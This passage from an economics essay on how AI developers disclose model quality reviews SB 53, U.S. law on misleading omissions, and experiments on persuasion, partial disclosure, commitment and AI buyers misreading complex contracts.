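Under California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, a large developer that releases a new frontier model has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require a developer to publish how often its model makes mistakes with insurance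 claims.

General law on misleading statements can also cover omissions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a claim or an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Under a common statement of American tort law, a half-truth can be fraudulent if the speaker knows that the omission makes the rest materially misleading.

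In the insurance example, a developer that keeps to its announced rule isn't misleading anyone, but one that announces the rule and then recommends every model has made a false promise about how it chooses. The best score out of 27 is harder to classify because it is accurate, but misleading if customers reasonably take it for the result of a single test.

These laws put the developer closer to verifiable disclosure than to cheap talk. Inventing a result is risky, especially when the customer can later test the model, but omitting one is usually legal unless a specific duty applies or the omission makes something else misleading. Customers still can't see most of the rules developers use to decide what to show, so the laws provide much less of the commitment that the 2/7 scheme needs.

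## Whether buyers act on partial disclosure in experiments

For the 2/7 scheme to work, the insurance firm must calculate that three in five recommended models are good, and then buy even though it expects to gain nothing. Experimenters have tested parts of this behaviour on students, online workers and AI agents. Their subjects usually respond to disclosure in the direction Bayes's rule implies, but less strongly, and some seem to want a deal that does better than break even.

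### Sellers that recommend bad goods

The closest test of obedience was GLEE, a competition in which software agents play economic games against each other and against people. In its persuasion game, a seller offers the same buyer 20 items, one at a time, at a fixed price. The seller knows whether each item is good and sends a message, and the buyer then decides whether to buy.

In August 2026, Galat and Rizoiu entered four automated sellers that recommended every good item and a share of the bad ones. In each of 7,391 games, a program picked that share at random from none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. Galat and Rizoiu registered their analysis before they saw any results. The main figures come from 6,425 games in which the sellers sent either a yes-or-no message or a standard sentence.

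In some of these games, the average item was worth at least its price, so a buyer who follows Bayes's rule should buy even from a seller that recommends everything. Honest sellers sold 61.3 percent of the maximum, and sellers that recommended everything sold 80.7 percent. The increase of 19.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 14.7 to 24.1) was 52 percent of what it would have been if every buyer had followed Bayes's rule.

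That benchmark equals the share of bad items, so about 37 percent of the items must have been bad and 63 percent good. Honest sellers therefore sold almost exactly what they should have. The missing 48 percent arose because buyers turned down items from sellers that recommended everything, even though buying every time would have been profitable on average.

In other games, an average item was worth less than its price, as in the insurance example. A seller who recommends every bad item then exceeds the limit that a Bayesian buyer will tolerate, so sales should stop completely. Sales fell by only 0.067 of the maximum. Honest sellers sold in roughly 46 percent of rounds across all the games, so many buyers must have kept buying from sellers they should have ignored. A developer that recommended slightly too many bad models would probably lose some customers, rather than all of them at once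 as in the calculation for a single firm.

Buyers became warier with experience. Across all the games, they bought from sellers that recommended everything 78 percent of the time in the first round but 46 percent by the sixth, the same rate as for honest sellers. The sellers hadn't announced a rule, so buyers could discover it only from experience. A customer who signs one long contract doesn't get the chance to learn this way.

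Later comparisons, which weren't randomized, suggest that buyers want an item's expected value to exceed its price by some margin. Recommending every item worked when the average item was worth much more than its price, but did worse than the sellers' usual approach when it was worth only a little more. If half the items are good, the switch came when the average item was worth about 1.5 times its price. This is a problem for the theory because most of its optimal schemes leave the customer with no margin.

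The sellers usually started out mostly honest and recommended everything towards the end, as a seller with a good reputation to exploit might. In a short trial against that approach, a seller using the best rule from the experiment gained only 0.038, with a confidence interval from −0.030 to 0.107. So the gain of 0.194 comes from abandoning complete honesty, and a seller that already exaggerates at the right moments has little left to gain. More persuasive wording sold slightly less than the standard sentence, though the difference could be due to chance.

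The experiment mainly tests whether buyers update their beliefs correctly and act on them. It has some weaknesses as evidence about AI customers. Most competitors were trying to climb a ranking, and a company spending its own money might be more careful. The mix of opponents changed by the hour, and the confidence intervals don't account for the same opponent appearing in many games. Galat and Rizoiu don't report people's choices separately from those of software agents. Each seller faced one buyer at a time and couldn't change the price, so the results don't show whether a discount would have worked as well as a better recommendation.

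### People choosing among AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied 330 people recruited online. Each made 30 decisions, ten on whether a skin growth was cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins either way.

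Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones, which economists call "lemons", 15 percent. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants saw a new set after every decision, so they couldn't stick with a system that had worked before.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. This is the same kind of partial disclosure as recommending all the good models and some of the bad ones. The next table shows how many coins a participant could expect to gain per decision by delegating instead of answering alone. The figures for groups with labels assume that the participant picks a system labeled high-accuracy.

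| Lemons among ten systems | Gain from delegating, names only | Gain from delegating, accuracy labels | Decisions delegated, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 7.69 | 60% |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | 48% |
| 9 | −9.75 | −6.38 | 33% |

(These gains follow from the accuracy rates above. Erlei and colleagues print slightly different values, by up to 1.5 coins, but with the same signs.)

A participant who updated correctly and cared only about average earnings would delegate every decision when delegating raised those earnings and none when it lowered them. With six lemons, the labels should therefore have raised delegation from no decisions to all of them. But labels had no detectable effect on how often people delegated in any of the three markets. With nine lemons, nobody in either group should have delegated, yet participants still delegated a third of their decisions. Like buyers in the GLEE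 games, they delegated too little when it was worthwhile and too much when it wasn't.

This is partly because participants misjudged how common lemons were. They overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds of feedback.

But the labels did change which systems people chose. Participants who saw them picked fewer lemons. Over each set of ten decisions, they earned about 36 more coins when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six, or roughly one extra correct answer. If business customers behaved the same way, a developer's disclosures would mostly win sales from rival developers and persuade few new customers to use AI.

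Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the labels less well as lemons became more common, reporting that participants with labels chose lemons 15 percentage points too often when there were six lemons and 55 points too often when there were nine. The second figure can't be right. With nine lemons, three of the four systems with high accuracy labels are lemons, so even a participant who uses the labels perfectly picks a lemon 75 percent of the time, and an excess of 55 points would bring the rate to 130 percent. Their regression suggests a true rate of around 80 percent. If so, participants who delegated in this market used the labels quite well, but they were wrong to delegate.

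A final group of 30 people faced nine lemons but also saw a data quality score, which let them identify the one good system with certainty. They delegated only 57.7 percent of decisions to it, although it was right far more often than they were. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI regardless of the evidence. The group was small and saw only the worst of the three markets, but the result suggests a developer can lose sales even after proving its model is good.

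This experiment tests only whether participants update correctly. The researchers assigned the labels, so participants had no reason to wonder what a developer was trying to hide. To use an AI system's answer, participants gave up their own instead of paying money, so nobody could offer them a discount.

### Whether commitment matters to the receiver

Laboratory experiments on commitment include a strategic sender. The most relevant is *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019), a working paper whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 2022. They recruited 384 students at New York University and put them in new pairs for each of 25 rounds. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. A receiver who learns nothing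 useful from the sender should guess blue, so the sender has to persuade the receiver to guess red.

The sender first announced a rule for choosing messages. That rule determined the message with a known probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent. Otherwise, the message came from a separate choice the sender made privately after seeing the ball. In half the groups, the sender could send any message, while in the other half, the sender could only name the true colour or say nothing.

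Receivers understood what commitment meant. When the announced rule implied that a ball was probably red if the message was "red", receivers who saw that message guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the rule was certain to apply than if it applied only 20 percent of the time. When senders could not lie, the corresponding difference for receivers who got no message was 56 points. Receivers were right to be suspicious, because when senders could lie and the rule applied 80 percent of the time, the messages senders chose after seeing the ball were almost worthless.

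The table shows how much a receiver could learn from the senders, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. A value of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they fully revealed the colour.

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Predicted, lying possible | Observed, lying possible | Predicted, lying impossible | Observed, lying impossible |
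|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. But in the last row, senders revealed much more when they couldn't lie, although the ability to lie should have made no difference, because a sender who is bound to a rule can get the same result with or without it. The gap was even wider in receivers' actual guesses, whose correlation with the ball's colour was 0.68 when lying was impossible and 0.22 when it was possible. Fréchette and colleagues see this as a new argument for making it harder to misreport information. The result also supports laws that punish developers for false claims, even if those developers could bind themselves to a disclosure rule.

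Fréchette and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to senders, some of whom behaved as if they had no commitment. When senders had full commitment and were free to lie, about 35 percent of the rules they announced gave the receiver almost no information, and a sender with such a rule could expect to earn very little. The rules that worked best with real receivers were either partly informative or almost completely truthful, and only 44 percent of the rules fell into those two groups. A developer could make the same mistake by announcing a test so easy that passing it gives customers almost no information.

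### How a customer's margin changes revenue

Receivers weren't perfect Bayesians either. A perfect Bayesian would have guessed red once its probability passed 50 percent. Most receivers also used a threshold, but it varied from person to person, so the share guessing red rose gradually with the probability instead of jumping at 50 percent.

Suppose the firms in the insurance example are such customers. Before paying 60, each needs a different degree of confidence that the model is good, with these thresholds spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8. If the developer recommends 2/7 of bad models, a recommendation raises the firms' belief to exactly 0.6 and almost nobody buys. The developer does best by recommending only about one bad model in nine, which raises the belief to 0.8 and persuades every firm. It then sells 37.5 percent of the time and earns 22.5 on average, compared with 30 in the original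 example and 18 under full disclosure. The extra confidence that firms require therefore cuts the gain from partial disclosure from 12 to 4.5.

If the developer can choose its price, though, disclosure still adds nothing to revenue. The most cautious firm buys only if it expects to get at least 4/3 of what it pays. The developer could charge 22.5, disclose nothing and always sell, or charge 75, disclose everything and sell 30 percent of the time. Either way, it earns 22.5 on average. A margin proportional to the price lowers revenue under every disclosure scheme, but it doesn't change which scheme is best as long as the margin is the same whatever the developer discloses.

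Disclosure and discounts may not be interchangeable for real people. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment by Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019) in which senders influenced receivers either by designing information or by offering money. Senders kept more of the gains when they used information. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of disclosure and discounts, but the experiment simplified the task by building some of the predicted behaviour into the options it gave subjects.

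### What people infer from silence

Unravelling depends on the different assumption that customers treat missing results as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' predictions of receivers' behaviour were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions.

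The earlier example of a model worth anything from 0 to 1 shows how profitable this can be. If customers are fully suspicious, every developer discloses and average revenue is 0.5. If customers instead assume that an undisclosed model is average, they will pay 0.5 for it. Developers whose models are worth less than that stay silent and charge 0.5, while the others disclose and charge what their models are worth. Average revenue rises to 0.625. The extra 0.125 comes from customers overpaying for undisclosed models, which are worth only 0.25 on average.

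If customers were Bayesian, no form of disclosure could have raised revenue above 0.5 in this example. The gain therefore comes from customers' mistakes, unlike the gain from the 2/7 scheme, which occurs even when customers make no mistakes.

Feedback seems to correct the mistake. Subjects in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues learned the outcome after every round, and the analysis covers only the last ten rounds. By then, senders who had little commitment and couldn't lie were revealing nearly everything (0.90 in the table). Customers who pay by usage get this sort of feedback every month, while a firm that chooses a model once every few years gets very little.

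Experience doesn't always produce full disclosure outside the laboratory. Fréchette and colleagues cite studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which unravelling failed even though consumers buy food all the time. They also review several cheap-talk experiments in which receivers were too trusting. In one, communication led to more trade than the theory allows, partly because buyers believed claims that nobody could check. The likely victims of a misleading AI sales pitch are therefore first-time buyers who can't test the model.

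### AI buyers and complicated prices

Companies may increasingly leave purchasing to AI agents, which could be better at probability than students are. There is some evidence that language models revise their opinions sensibly. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), 45 people reviewed a model's reactions to arguments and generally found them reasonable. But this doesn't show whether a model would act on its revised opinions when making a purchase.

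Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, studied purchases directly, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the buyer. The model could buy one of two simulated subscription services or neither. Each seller could add a markup of 0, 4 or 8 to its monthly price and write the same contract in a plain style or one of two more complicated styles. The model was given its value for each service and all the contract terms, so the experiment tests how it responds to price, not to hidden quality.

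Ning compared two ways of helping the model. In one, the model wrote a formula for the cost of each contract, and a program did the arithmetic and picked the better offer. In the other, the model received the correct total cost of each contract and chose the offer itself.

| Help for the AI buyer | Best choice made | Buyer's average gain, all prices equally likely | Buyer's average gain, sellers choose prices | Sellers' profit |
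|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 84.00% | 31.43 | 32.92 | 49.43 |
| Correct totals | 68.57% | 26.47 | 53.06 | 34.92 |

When every combination of markups and contract styles was equally likely, the buyer with the calculator made better choices and gained more. To find out what sellers would offer, Ning used the buyer's responses to every combination to calculate which prices and contract styles neither seller would want to change. The ranking reversed under those offers. Sellers facing the buyer with the calculator added a markup of 4 and complicated their contracts, while sellers facing a buyer that knew the totals added no markup.

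The calculator's remaining mistakes explain the difference. In one case, the model left charges out of its formulas, and the program picked an offer worth 60 to the buyer over one worth 121.2. Such mistakes can make complexity profitable. A seller with a markup of 4, facing a rival with the same markup and a moderately complicated contract, earned 17.73 from a plain contract and 28.23 from a moderately complicated one. If it had kept the moderately complicated contract but dropped its markup to zero, its profit would have fallen to 20.40. When the buyer knew the totals, a seller with a plain contract earned 34.20 by dropping its markup and 31.87 by keeping it.

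The reversal is uncertain because the advantage of correct totals ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 when Ning recalculated the sellers' choices on random samples of the 48 test scenarios. The sellers were also hypothetical, and nobody observed real companies adjusting their prices to an AI buyer. A more capable model might make too few arithmetic mistakes for complicated contracts to be profitable.

Even so, Ning's result adds a complication that disclosure theory leaves out. A customer can know everything about a model's quality and still pay too much because it misreads the contract. There are many ways to misread a deal that combines a token price, a minimum spend and a volume discount.

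### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments combines private messages, several customers and prices that adjust to what customers have been told. Galat and Rizoiu's sellers had one buyer at a time and a fixed price. Ning's sellers could set prices, but they had no private information about quality and couldn't charge one buyer more than another. The other experiments had no money price.

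The private briefing to the retailer is therefore untested, and so is the developer's advice to customers competing for scarce access. A laboratory experiment could easily test the briefing. One subject would play the bank and another the retailer, both would face a price of 0.45, and only the retailer would learn whether quality was above 0.5. In theory, the developer earns 0.675 with the briefing, compared with 0.6 if it charges 0.3 and discloses nothing.

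The retailer only breaks even in both cases, so some subjects in that role would probably refuse to buy. If a third of them did, revenue would fall to 0.6 with the briefing and 0.5 without it, so the briefing would still bring in more. The bank's behaviour is harder to predict. It should keep paying 0.45 for a model worth 0.5 on average, even though it knows the retailer has been told something the bank hasn't. A subject in the bank's role might well ask what the retailer heard, or refuse to buy until somebody explained.
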